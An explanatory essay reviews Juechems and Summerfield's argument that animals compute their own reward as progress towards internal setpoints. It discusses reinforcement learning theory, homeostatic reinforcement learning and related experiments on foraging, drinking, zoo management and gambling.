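# Juechems and Summerfield's account of where value comes from

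## The problem: animals receive no reward from the world

*Where does value come from?* (2019) is an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by the Oxford researchers Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield. It concerns reinforcement learning (RL), the theory of how an agent can use a numerical score of each outcome to learn which actions to take. Engineers use RL to build programs that play board games and video games, and psychologists and neuroscientists use it to explain how animals learn from reward. The engineers supply the score, but Juechems and Summerfield argue that nobody supplies it to an animal, so the animal has to compute it. They propose that it does so by measuring its progress towards internal states that it seeks, such as being fed, being warm and, in humans, being financially secure or becoming a lawyer. They present this as a neglected part of the explanation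 of behaviour and concede that other processes work alongside it.

### Reinforcement learning and the reward hypothesis

RL describes behaviour as a loop. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action that affects what happens next, and receives a reward, which is a single number. The rule that assigns these numbers to outcomes is the reward function. The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, and later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward's weight with each step of delay:

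G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 if it comes on the next step, 9 one step later and 8.1 a step after that. An agent with γ near 0 cares only about the next reward, while one with γ near 1 will give up a small reward now for a larger one later. In many RL methods, the agent also uses experience to learn a value function, an estimate of the return it can expect from each situation. It does not learn the reward function, which is given as part of the problem.

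Juechems and Summerfield illustrate the loop with *Ms. Pac-Man*, an arcade game in which the player moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. An RL program receives the picture on the screen as its observation. It also receives the change in score through a separate input, and this is its reward, so it gets a positive number when it eats a pellet. A person playing the game gets only the picture. The score may be on the screen too, but only as digits, and she has to work out that they measure success and then care about them.

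Behind the use of a single number lies the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward: all goals can be described as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that some reward function and discount factor reproduce the ranking if and only if it obeys five axioms:

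- Completeness: the ranking compares any two gambles, if only to call them equal.
- Transitivity: it contains no cycles.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two gambles does not change which of them ranks higher.
- Continuity: between a better and a worse outcome there is always a mixture exactly as good as any outcome that ranks between them.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on the event.

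None of these axioms concerns the source of the reward. Juechems and Summerfield use "reward hypothesis" for a stronger assumption that they find in the behavioural sciences. It holds that the environment sends out signals of cost and benefit, which the animal senses directly. They argue mainly against this added claim, and one can reject it while keeping Sutton's claim about goals.

### The reward paradox

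Juechems and Summerfield start from the fact that reinforcement learning (RL) explains how reward shapes behaviour but not where the reward function comes from. Andrew Barto, who helped to found the field, observes in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012) that the mathematics takes the reward signal as given and doesn't address the processes that generate it. He considers this an advantage, because a theory that assumes nothing about the source of reward applies to many problems.

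In machine learning, a researcher defines the reward. Juechems and Summerfield give the example of a self-driving car, whose designer might reward it for reaching the destination quickly and penalize it for breaking traffic laws. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise treats the reward function as something the user has to define. As Bowling and colleagues note, the designer may demonstrate the behaviour she wants or rank examples of it instead of writing out the numbers, but the goal is still hers. Some engineers also build agents that generate part of their own reward, such as a bonus for exploring. Juechems and Summerfield reply that in most cases this bonus supplements an outside reward rather than replaces it.

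Nature has no such designer. When a bird turns over a leaf, nothing in the wood sends it a reward signal. Juechems and Summerfield also argue that animals lack an input channel for reward separate from the ordinary senses, though they say only that it is not "obvious" that such a channel exists. This caution is needed because some researchers have called the brain's dopamine neurons a "reward retina", as if these cells sensed reward the way the eye senses light. The comparison is weak because light reaches the retina from outside, whereas dopamine neurons receive signals from other neurons that have already distinguished good from bad.

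An animal therefore receives only sensations from the world, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and must turn them into reward itself. In the article's words, "stimulus value must be inferred by the agent, not conferred by the world". Yet the leading theory of how animals learn from reward assumes that the world provides it. Juechems and Summerfield call this conflict the reward paradox.

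### Reward that cannot be stored, and reward of a single kind

Juechems and Summerfield also object that an agent in standard RL can neither keep its reward nor exchange it. A program playing a video game uses points to update its estimates, but it cannot save them to spend later in the game. Animals store what they gain, as body fat or, in humans, as money in a bank account, and can trade one store for another.

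Distinguishing two meanings of "reward" answers much of this complaint. Barto, following the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, separates rewards, which are objects or events such as food, from reward signals, which neurons produce. An animal can store food but not the signal. An RL model can include fat reserves or a bank balance in its description of the agent's situation, and can let the reward signal depend on them. The complaint is therefore valid only against researchers who leave these stores out. For example, experimenters usually end a session when a monkey working for sips of liquid is no longer thirsty enough to continue, so they leave out the change of state that a theory of motivation should explain.

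Juechems and Summerfield also object that standard reward has only one dimension, while an animal has to look after its food, water, warmth and social standing all at once. They acknowledge that a branch of the field, multi-objective RL, drops this restriction. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), who cite their article, point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that having many needs does not in itself rule out a one-dimensional reward. A fixed formula can combine any number of needs into one number, and if the importance of each need varies with the situation, the modeller can add the situation to the formula's inputs.

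Limits are harder to capture in a single reward than multiple goals are. Hamidi and Deacon give the example of an animal that must gather food while keeping its risk of death within a limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it wants as much food as possible at an expected risk of no more than 1 per cent. A distant meadow offers 10 units of food at a risk of 2 per cent, and a nearby hedge offers 4 units at 0.5 per cent. The meadow exceeds the limit, so the animal prefers the hedge. But suppose it spends half its time in its nest, with no food and no risk. Spending the other half in the meadow yields 5 units at 1 per cent, while spending it at the hedge yields 2 units at 0.25 per cent. Both are within the limit, so the animal prefers the meadow. Mixing the same third option into both choices has reversed the preference, which violates independence, so no single reward that the animal maximizes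 on average can represent this goal.

Other critics have found similar limits. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the agent's latest experience. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a single number cannot represent goods that can't be compared with each other, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the view of the computer scientist David Silver and his co-authors that weighted sums can cover an agent's various objectives. These arguments count against the reward hypothesis, but they give Juechems and Summerfield only limited support, because their own proposal, a version of homeostatic reinforcement learning, also sums the animal's needs into one number. They can still fairly claim that a model of an animal must represent the needs separately before it combines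 them.

### Natural selection as the source of reward

The most natural reply to the paradox is that evolution supplied the reward function. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a precise framework. Barto is one of the co-authors. They fix a learning agent, a set of reward functions that it could use, a range of environments in which it might live, and a fitness function F that scores a whole lifetime. For each reward function r, they place the agent in a sample of environments, let it learn from r for the length of its life, and score the resulting history h. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average fitness:

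r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in the set

This involves two nested searches. Within a lifetime, the agent looks for behaviour that earns a high return under whatever r it has. Across lifetimes, an outer search, which stands in for evolution, looks for a good r. The best reward function, r*, can never do worse than one that simply rewards the agent for fitness, because that function is always in the set. One of the experiments shows how much better r* can do.

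In this experiment, a simulated bird forages on a grid of nine squares, which walls divide into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can detect it only when standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps. The bird learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it, but the model represents the bird's situation only by what the bird senses at the moment, so it cannot record which corridors the bird has just found empty. The candidate reward functions are weighted sums of two terms. One term rewards the bird for having just eaten. The other rewards it for taking an action that it has not taken recently in the same situation, and equals 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in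 that situation.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average number of worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted food where it had eaten before, and it got stuck. The best reward function put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, which kept the bird searching the corridors one after another despite its faulty model. Singh and colleagues conclude that a good reward function makes up for the agent's limitations, and that this is why evolution would make play and exploration rewarding as well as food.

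The framework solves part of the problem, because a process that acts only on whole lifetimes can determine what an animal finds rewarding from moment to moment, without anyone scoring its individual actions. But the experiment supports a narrower claim. Singh and colleagues chose the two terms themselves, on the intuition that the bird would need to keep exploring, and the search only had to find the weights. The experiment doesn't address how a nervous system comes to compute such terms.

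Juechems and Summerfield do not cite this work, but they answer the evolutionary reply in its general form. They accept it for basic needs such as hunger and fatigue, which the hypothalamus signals to the dopamine neurons. They doubt that fast, inherited mechanisms for turning sensations into pleasure are a complete explanation, since the value of a hamburger depends on a person's state and circumstances. This is a fair objection to a reward function that attaches a fixed pleasure to each taste, but a weaker one to the framework of Singh and colleagues, in which reward may depend on the agent's entire history. Hamidi and Deacon add that homeostatic theories also rely on evolution to explain where the desired states came from.

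### An agent smaller than the animal

Barto's chapter contains a deeper reply. He denies that RL ever assumed a reward from the outside world. To him, the "agent" of RL is only the component of an animal that learns from reward. Everything else, including the rest of the animal's body and brain, is that component's environment. The "critic", the part of the environment that issues the reward signal, is therefore inside the nervous system. A pat on the head may trigger it, or a drink of water when the animal is thirsty, or just the recall of a memory. Barto still places the critic outside the agent because the agent must not have complete control over its own reward. Singh and colleagues, who credit the point to Sutton and Barto's textbook, call the usual diagram of agent and environment "seriously misleading" when applied to animals.

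If Barto is right, the paradox is less sharp. Juechems and Summerfield conclude that an animal's rewards must be intrinsic, and Barto had written seven years earlier that all reward signals arise within the organism. They are disputing a view of RL that is common among psychologists and that the standard diagram encourages.

Juechems and Summerfield consider a simple reply to this problem, in which a modeller counts bodily states as part of the environment. "I am hungry" is then a fact external to the agent, like the presence of an apple. They allow that this may work for hunger but argue that it is harder to defend for states of mind. A hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian, but moods and moral attitudes don't seem to be properties of the external environment.

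This objection to Barto fails because Juechems and Summerfield take "external" to mean outside the person. Barto means outside the learning component, and he explicitly counts memories and beliefs as part of the environment. Exam nerves fit his scheme easily, because nobody can switch them off at will. The vegetarian is a harder case, because she may have reasoned her way to her principle and may yet reason her way out of it. If the part of her that chooses what to eat also chooses the standard for judging food, the line between agent and critic is no longer clear. This is the stronger form of the objection, but Juechems and Summerfield do not develop it.

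The problem with Barto's reply is that it can accommodate almost any behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that, in the extreme case, one can take any fixed rule that picks one action in each situation and write a reward function that gives +1 for following the rule and −1 for breaking it. A modeller could thus give the vegetarian +1 for refusing the hamburger. The model would correctly predict her refusal but wouldn't explain it, because the modeller had already written the refusal into the reward function.

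So the reward paradox exposes a gap in the explanation of animal behaviour, not a contradiction within RL. The theory permits an agent to compute its reward from its own observations, and Bowling and colleagues prove their main theorem for that case. Evolution can explain why an animal has a reward function that served its ancestors well, and Barto's boundary shows where in the body the reward could be computed. But neither specifies the rule a particular brain uses to value a hamburger, given how hungry or worried the animal is.

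## Value as movement towards a setpoint

Juechems and Summerfield resolve the reward paradox by treating reward as progress towards a setpoint. A drink rewards a thirsty animal because it brings the animal closer to being well hydrated. The idea comes from a psychological theory of the 1940s, which two neuroscientists later turned into equations.

### From Hull to homeostatic reinforcement learning

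The psychologist Clark Hull published his drive reduction theory in 1943. In this theory, a need is a departure of the body from its best state, such as a shortage of water, and a drive is the motivation that the need produces. Anything that reduces the drive acts as a reward, and the animal learns to repeat the actions that led to it. The theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it had trouble explaining why animals eat and drink before they are short of anything, or why people work for money, which reduces no bodily drive by itself. It also wrongly predicted that food injected into a vein would act as a reward, since this reduces the drive.

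Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin combined Hull's idea with RL, first in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and more fully in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). The model's learning component explains why people value money, because an RL agent comes to value whatever predicts a later reward. It also explains why animals act before they are in need, since an agent that maximizes its return can accept a small deviation from its setpoint now to avoid a larger one later.

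Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with an experiment from 1980, in which rats received a warning cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, which showed that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent that could either warm itself at the cue or do nothing learned the same response, because warming itself early reduced its total deviation from its setpoint over the next 24 hours.

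The theory covers only rewards linked to a regulatory system in the body. Keramati and Gutkin call extending it to social rewards and novelty a key challenge for the future, and Juechems and Summerfield attempt to do this.

### How the model computes reward

The model describes the animal's internal state as a list of variables, h₁, h₂ and so on, which might stand for hydration, blood sugar and temperature. Each has a setpoint, h₁*, h₂* and so on. The drive D is the distance between the two lists:

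D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for a step is how much the drive falls, D(t) − D(t+1), and it is negative if the drive rises. Juechems and Summerfield use the same formula with different letters. They also let the internal state drift by itself, as thirst grows when an animal doesn't drink.

The exponents n and m determine how the needs combine. If both equal 1, the drive is the sum of the deficits. This sum is the city-block distance, the length of a walk between two points on a grid of streets. (Keramati and Gutkin call it Euclidean, but the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance requires both exponents to be 2, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) state in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*.) Under the city-block distance, each unit of food or water earns a reward of 1 until the animal has met that need, however large its other needs are.

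The Euclidean distance matches animal behaviour more closely. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. Its drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of water reduces the drive to √(3² + 3²) = 4.24, and the reward is the size of that reduction, 0.76. The same calculation gives the other rewards in the table.

| Water deficit | Food deficit | What the animal receives | Reward |
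|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 water | 0.76 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 food | 0.53 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 water | 0.16 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 water | −0.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 water and 1 food | 1.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 food | 1.18 |

The value of water depends on need. A unit is worth 0.76 when the animal is very thirsty and 0.16 when it is nearly satisfied. Returns also diminish. If the animal in the top row drinks four units one after another, the units are worth 0.76, 0.64, 0.44 and 0.16. A fifth unit takes it past the setpoint and counts as a punishment. When both needs are equally large, a mixture of food and water is worth more than the same quantity of food alone.

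Juechems and Summerfield sometimes simplify the model by saying that the animal attends to whichever need is greatest. That is true only when the exponents are large, because the biggest deficit then outweighs all the others in the sum. With the Euclidean distance, the hungry and thirsty animal in the table still gets more than two-thirds as much value from food as from water.

They also point out that when a thirsty monkey works for water in a laboratory, its drive falls by the volume it drinks, so standard RL and the homeostatic model give the same reward. If drive is the Euclidean distance from the setpoint, this is exactly true only if the monkey has no unmet need besides thirst. The drive then equals the water deficit, and each unit of water earns a reward of 1 whether the monkey is 40 or 4 units short.

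This last result is a weakness of the Euclidean version, since a very thirsty animal surely values a sip more than a slightly thirsty one does. Keramati and Gutkin therefore recommend exponents with n > m > 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the deficit, and an animal 4 units short of its setpoint gets rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1 from successive units. The animal also avoids risk, because two units for certain give a reward of 12, whereas an even chance of four units or none gives 8 on average.

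With such exponents, the model reproduces four known patterns. Larger portions are more rewarding, deprivation makes food more rewarding, one need suppresses interest in others (hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, for example), and animals tend to avoid risk. This is weak evidence for the model, because Keramati and Gutkin chose the exponents to produce these patterns, but it shows that a single formula can cover all four. The model also has some physiological support. The hormone ghrelin, which signals hunger, excites dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin, which signal stored energy, inhibit them.

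### Why maximizing this reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem concerns the return, the discounted sum of these rewards. Written out, it is:

G = [D(0) − D(1)] + γ[D(1) − D(2)] + γ²[D(2) − D(3)] + …

Every drive after D(0) appears twice, once with a minus sign and then, one step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting these pairs gives:

G = D(0) − (1 − γ)[D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + …]

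The proof covers paths that end at the setpoint, and the same algebra works for an endless path if the drive stays within some limit. If γ is less than 1, the animal can raise its return only by lowering the discounted sum of its later drives, because it cannot change D(0), its drive at the start. Maximizing reward is therefore the same objective as minimizing deviation from the setpoints.

Suppose two animals each have an initial drive of 5 and a γ of 0.9. One reduces its drive by 1 on each step and earns a return of 4.10. The other does nothing for four steps, removes the whole drive on the fifth, and earns 3.28. Both end up satisfied, but the second is in greater need until the fifth step. The theorem also predicts that if an animal must take two outcomes, one that reduces its deviation and one that increases it by the same amount, it should take the helpful one first.

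Without discounting, at γ = 1, the sum in brackets drops out and the return is the starting drive minus the final drive. Both animals then get a return of 5, as would an animal that first let its drive climb to 50 and nearly died. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, and suggest that this is why discounting exists. The conclusion depends on how they define reward. If the animal instead received a penalty equal to its drive on every step, it would have reason to avoid a long or dangerous detour even without discounting. The danger of not discounting also seems less severe in their own simulations, where agents that could move a single internal variable up or down learned to stay within bounds even when γ was 1, because they were punished for each step away from the setpoint soon after they began to wander.

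The equation also limits reward. Drives are never negative, so the return can't exceed D(0), which means an animal can gain no more than it lacks at the start. It can't increase its return by starving itself to enjoy the meal afterwards, because the loss comes first and discounting shrinks the later gain. The limit holds only if the reward includes the drift of the internal state. Suppose an animal loses one unit of water on every step and drinks one unit to replace it. Its drive doesn't change, so it gets no reward. If a modeller counted the drinks but not the losses, the animal would get a reward on every step for ever.

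### The relation to reward shaping

Engineers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, but the agent may pursue those rewards instead. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one method, potential-based shaping, never changes which policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential. Each time the agent moves to a new state, it receives an extra reward equal to the new state's potential, multiplied by the discount factor γ, minus the old state's potential.

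If the potential of a state is minus its drive, the shaping reward is D(t) − γD(t+1). This differs from the homeostatic reward only by the factor γ, but the effect is very different. The discounted shaping rewards cancel in pairs and always add up to D(0), provided the drive stays bounded, so every policy earns the same. An animal with this reward and no other would have no reason to prefer eating to starving. The homeostatic reward can be split into two parts:

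D(t) − D(t+1) = [D(t) − γD(t+1)] − (1 − γ)D(t+1)

The part in brackets is shaping, which can speed up learning but does not affect what is worth doing. All of the animal's long-run motivation comes from the other part, a small penalty on every step for the drive that remains. So although reward in the model is progress, the animal ultimately cares about how much need it suffers and for how long.

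Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, goes further and suggests there may be no external reward at all, only shaping. On this view, evolution has given animals a function that uses their internal state to estimate something like expected lifetime, and changes in the estimate take the place of reward. Dayan does not use discounting, so the changes add up to the difference between the last estimate and the first. The difficulty, as in Keramati and Gutkin's case of γ = 1, is that the route an animal takes makes no difference to its total. Shaping can help an animal find what is good for it sooner, but something else has to make one route better than another.

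### Whether the agent still maximizes reward

Juechems and Summerfield say their view emphasizes the desire to realize goal states "rather than maximise reward". Their equations don't support so sharp a contrast. The model changes where the reward comes from, but the animal still maximizes the discounted sum of a single number.

A homeostatic agent ranks its possible futures by an expected discounted sum, and it can compute each term from its own internal state. Its goal therefore satisfies all five axioms of Bowling and colleagues, which makes it an example of the reward hypothesis.

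The model does require a good description of the agent's state. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that dislikes variation in its total reward. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1 itself. If it dislikes variation enough, it picks the opposite of what it received. No reward based only on its latest experience can produce this behaviour, unless the agent's state includes what it received earlier. In the homeostatic model, the internal state keeps that record.

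A more recent paper, *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025), studies agents that keep a running total of what they have gathered and whose goals may concern any feature of the probability distribution of the final total. Ávila Pires and colleagues formalize homeostatic regulation as minimizing the expected distance between the final total and a setpoint. They prove that a goal defined on this distribution can be turned into ordinary reward maximization only if it amounts to maximizing the average of some function of the total and discounting does not change how the goal ranks outcomes. Distance from a setpoint can meet both conditions. Without discounting, the corresponding reward is D(t) − D(t+1), and they identify their construction with Keramati and Gutkin's.

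When γ = 1, the return depends only on the first and last drives. This is not a defect if all that matters is finishing as close as possible to the setpoint. An agent with this aim seeks to realize a goal state, as Juechems and Summerfield want, and it does so by maximizing reward.

Their contrast would be correct for stricter goals. They call the pursuit of goal states "constraint satisfaction", and some constraints, such as the foraging animal's limit on its risk of death, cannot be expressed as rewards. Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of an agent for which every chance of a negative total, large or small, is equally unacceptable. No reward function reproduces that goal. But a distance is less strict, because other benefits can outweigh a small risk of a large deficit. Even a firm constraint can often be handled with rewards, because if some policy is certain to satisfy it,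 an agent that minimizes the expected size of its violations will satisfy it too.

Another way to avoid a single reward is to give each need its own learner. Yoshida and colleagues describe work from 2023 in which separate sub-agents each learned to serve one need and competed to control the next action. Together, the sub-agents learned more efficiently in complex environments than a single agent did. This design fits Juechems and Summerfield's emphasis on value having many dimensions better than their own equations do.

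### Eating without need

Drive reduction theory declined partly because animals seek things that don't reduce a drive, and sometimes ignore things that do. For example, animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink water sweetened with saccharin, which provides no energy.

Keramati and Gutkin reply that an animal can't wait until it has digested a meal to learn what the meal was worth. It estimates the meal's effect from taste and smell, and its reward is the fall in drive that it expects. This explains why dopamine neurons respond immediately to unexpected food. Saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness leads the animal to overestimate its benefit. Food that bypasses the mouth isn't rewarding because the animal has no taste to judge it by.

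They support this with an experiment from 1969. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one, which gave some animals water by mouth and sent the same amount through a tube into the stomachs of the others. The animals that drank the water switched to the yellow key and stopped when they had had enough. The others never took to it. Taste therefore determined what the animals learned, but the total amount of water they received, by mouth or by tube, determined when they were satisfied and stopped.

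The model reproduces both results, but Keramati and Gutkin build in the failure to learn by assuming that the animal's estimate is correct for water in the mouth and zero for water in the stomach. An estimate of zero is too low as a general rule. Dayan reviews experiments in which an animal licks one liquid while a tube delivers another to its stomach. The animals learn to prefer flavours that come with nutritious deliveries, and signals from the gut reach the dopamine system through the vagus nerve. Yoshida and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. Animals can therefore learn from gut signals, but these signals arrive late and are hard to connect to a particular peck.

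Dayan's account of "liking", the immediate pleasure of a taste, combines the two signals. Taste supplies a quick first estimate, and the gut later corrects it. He simulated an agent that learned about three flavours. The sweet, nutritious one gained value quickly and kept it. The nutritious one without sweetness gained value slowly but ended up high, and the sweet one without nutrition gained value quickly and then lost it all. He knew of no experiment that had made this exact comparison. If he is right, saccharin's appeal should fade as the animal learns that it provides no nutrition. If the appeal never faded, that would be evidence against the view that it is only an estimation error.

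Keramati and Gutkin accept that mistaken estimates undermine their theorem, which holds only if the estimates are right on average. They also add a bonus T, which doesn't depend on need, to the reward for very tasty food. If the drive is the square of the deficit and each portion supplies K units, the bonus makes a portion as rewarding as it would be, without the bonus, to an animal whose setpoint was T/(2K) units higher. For example, a bonus of 4 on one-unit portions raises the effective setpoint by 2. Simulated agents offered such food did settle above their true setpoint. So we can't tell from overeating alone whether an animal likes the food beyond its needs or has a higher setpoint.

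Juechems and Summerfield note that the classic experiments have other explanations, but they concede that "liking" alone drives some behaviour, such as taking an extra bite of dessert when full. With this concession, the model no longer explains all value as progress towards a setpoint, because a bonus for pleasure doesn't come from one. Reward also no longer has a ceiling, since an animal that keeps using up energy can collect the bonus with every meal for as long as it lives.

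## Human goals as setpoints, and where the goals come from

Juechems and Summerfield extend the homeostatic model to human ambitions by proposing that people form new "cognitive setpoints" as they learn. A person's internal state includes variables such as financial stability, moral worth and physical health alongside hunger and thirst, each with a desired value. The drive is still the distance from all the setpoints together, so someone who advances her career while her health declines may end up further from her goals overall. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that wellbeing, in the ordinary sense, means keeping all these goals in balance.

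Juechems and Summerfield extend setpoints to human goals mainly because people work hard at tasks whose only apparent reward is finishing them, such as solving a puzzle or climbing a mountain. People will even complete a task they know will end in a net loss. Setpoints also give some emotions a natural place in the theory: satisfaction when a person reaches a goal, frustration when something blocks it, and disappointment when she gives it up. Juechems and Summerfield take this idea from *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly and colleagues, 2014).

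### Choosing a career

Juechems and Summerfield illustrate the proposal with a high-school student choosing a career. Model-based RL searches a tree of possible futures for the one with the highest return, so she would have to compare an impossibly large number of lives. Even ten decisions with five options each give almost ten million paths. They propose instead that she picks a goal state, such as being a lawyer, and then reduces her distance from it. To become a lawyer she needs a place at law school, which requires good exam results, so she studies tonight instead of seeing friends. O'Reilly and colleagues likewise argue that reasoning backward from a goal to an action takes less computation than projecting every action forward.

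Having a goal reduces the search the student has to do, but choosing the goal may need the same search. To prefer law to medicine for good reasons, she would have to predict how each career would turn out for her. She can avoid most of this work by considering two or three careers and relying on a rough impression of each, perhaps from a lawyer she admires. But an RL agent can take a similar shortcut, because a learned value function estimates how good an option is without following every path to its end. Juechems and Summerfield compare their student with an agent that doesn't use this shortcut. In their favour, an RL agent usually needs a lot of experience to learn good estimates, and the student has no experience of any career.

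Measuring the distance to the goal is also harder than it is for thirst. Juechems and Summerfield compare the student to a honeybee, which, on one theory, remembers a snapshot of its home and flies to make its view match the snapshot. This works because the view usually grows more similar as the bee gets closer. But a law student in debt may live less like a lawyer than a well-paid law-firm clerk does, yet be closer to becoming one. To know this, the student must know the route, so she has to plan before she can measure her progress. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that a full theory must explain how people learn which states bring a goal nearer.

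### The virtual zoo

Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues (2019), in *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, tested whether people keep two goals in balance. Participants in a brain scanner managed a series of virtual zoos. Each zoo started empty, and on each trial the participant chose between offers of varying numbers of lions and elephants. Pay depended on the number of whichever animal was scarcer, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Participants were more likely to choose the scarcer animal when the gap between the two totals was wide and when the offer of that animal was relatively generous. They gave the gap and the relative offer about equal weight, as the homeostatic model predicts for suitable exponents.

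These choices can't distinguish between the theories, because the pay rule makes balance profitable. Extra elephants earn nothing until there are enough lions to match them, so someone who cared only about money would restore the balance too. She would also take the offers into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her zoo has 5 lions and 6 elephants. She can have 1 lion or 5 elephants now, and 5 lions or 1 elephant on the next trial. If she takes the lion, she earns 6 on each trial, whatever she chooses next. If she takes the elephants and then the lions, she earns 5 and then 10.

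The experiment also showed that people didn't plan far ahead. Someone who considered only the next payment would always take the scarcer animal, however small the offer, because adding to the larger tally never raises the pay. So participants who weighed the offers either looked ahead a little or valued the animals for reasons outside the pay rule, perhaps as progress towards two setpoints. A better test would pay for the total number of animals. A reward maximizer would then ignore the balance, and any remaining preference for it would support the setpoint account. Juechems and Summerfield themselves regard the evidence as preliminary because the experiment eventually converted both animals into money.

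The brain recordings add some support. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline, tracked how much a choice reduced the imbalance rather than how many animals the participant received. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, also near the midline, tracked the size of the imbalance. Juechems's doctoral thesis, *Constructing value in the medial prefrontal cortex*, adds that this activity also reflected how likely participants were to act on the imbalance. But choosing the scarcer animal usually raises the pay as well as restoring the balance, so it is hard to tell which of the two a signal reflects. Juechems and colleagues also found that the striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, encoded outcomes regardless of balance, which is not what the homeostatic model would suggest for this part of the reward system.

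Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that brain activity that correlates with value may instead reflect attention, planned actions or vigour, which also correlate with value. Studies of people with brain damage avoid part of this problem, because they show what happens when a region stops working normally. Holton (2024), in a doctoral thesis, found that sustained activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex predicts how committed healthy people are to a goal, and that damage there reduces commitment. Patients with such damage did better than healthy people at tasks in which people tend to persist too long. This suggests that the region helps people stick to goals, but it doesn't show that it computes a distance to a setpoint.

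### Winnings, wages and shopping

*Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Encodes a Latent Estimate of Cumulative Reward* (Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, 2017) is an earlier brain-imaging study of a single resource, money. Participants accepted or rejected a series of gambles, grouped into separate episodes. To maximize their expected winnings, they needed to consider only the current gamble. Yet they took fewer risks as their winnings in an episode grew. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the running total, though the experimenters neither displayed it nor asked participants to remember it.

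A setpoint can produce this change. Suppose the drive is the square of the deficit, as in one version of Keramati and Gutkin's model, and a gamble offers an even chance of winning 4 or losing 2. For someone 10 units short of her target, a win reduces the drive by 64 and a loss increases it by 44, so she should accept. For someone 4 units short, a win reduces it by 16 and a loss increases it by 20, so she should refuse. Juechems and colleagues used a different model, in which each reward adjusts the function that turns utilities into choices. They suggest that people evolved to reduce the variation in their total winnings and so keep their resources above the level needed for survival.

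Juechems and Summerfield also cite birds that take risks at dusk to store enough energy for a cold night, but the same drive formula predicts that the birds would avoid those risks. For example, a bird might need 10 units to survive and have a choice between 8 for certain and an even chance of 12 or 2. Only the gamble gives it any chance of surviving. But if the setpoint is 10 and drive is the squared distance from it, the certain option leaves a drive of 4 and the gamble leaves an average drive of 34, so the model predicts that the bird will choose the certain option and die. To explain the risk-taking, the model needs a drive that depends on whether the bird reaches the threshold rather than how far it falls short.

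Setpoints don't easily explain how people value money, because people who get richer often want still more. Juechems and Summerfield respond by citing a 1997 study by the economist Colin Camerer and his colleagues, which found that New York taxi drivers tended to go home once they had earned a target amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. But the economist Henry Farber analysed all New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013 and concluded in 2015 that drivers generally work more when they can earn more, so the 1997 study is poor evidence for a wealth setpoint. Juechems and Summerfield also point to mental accounting, in which people set aside money for particular purposes and spend any unexpected surplus freely instead of moving it to another purpose. This fits a model with several separate needs, but doesn't show that people have a target for their total wealth.

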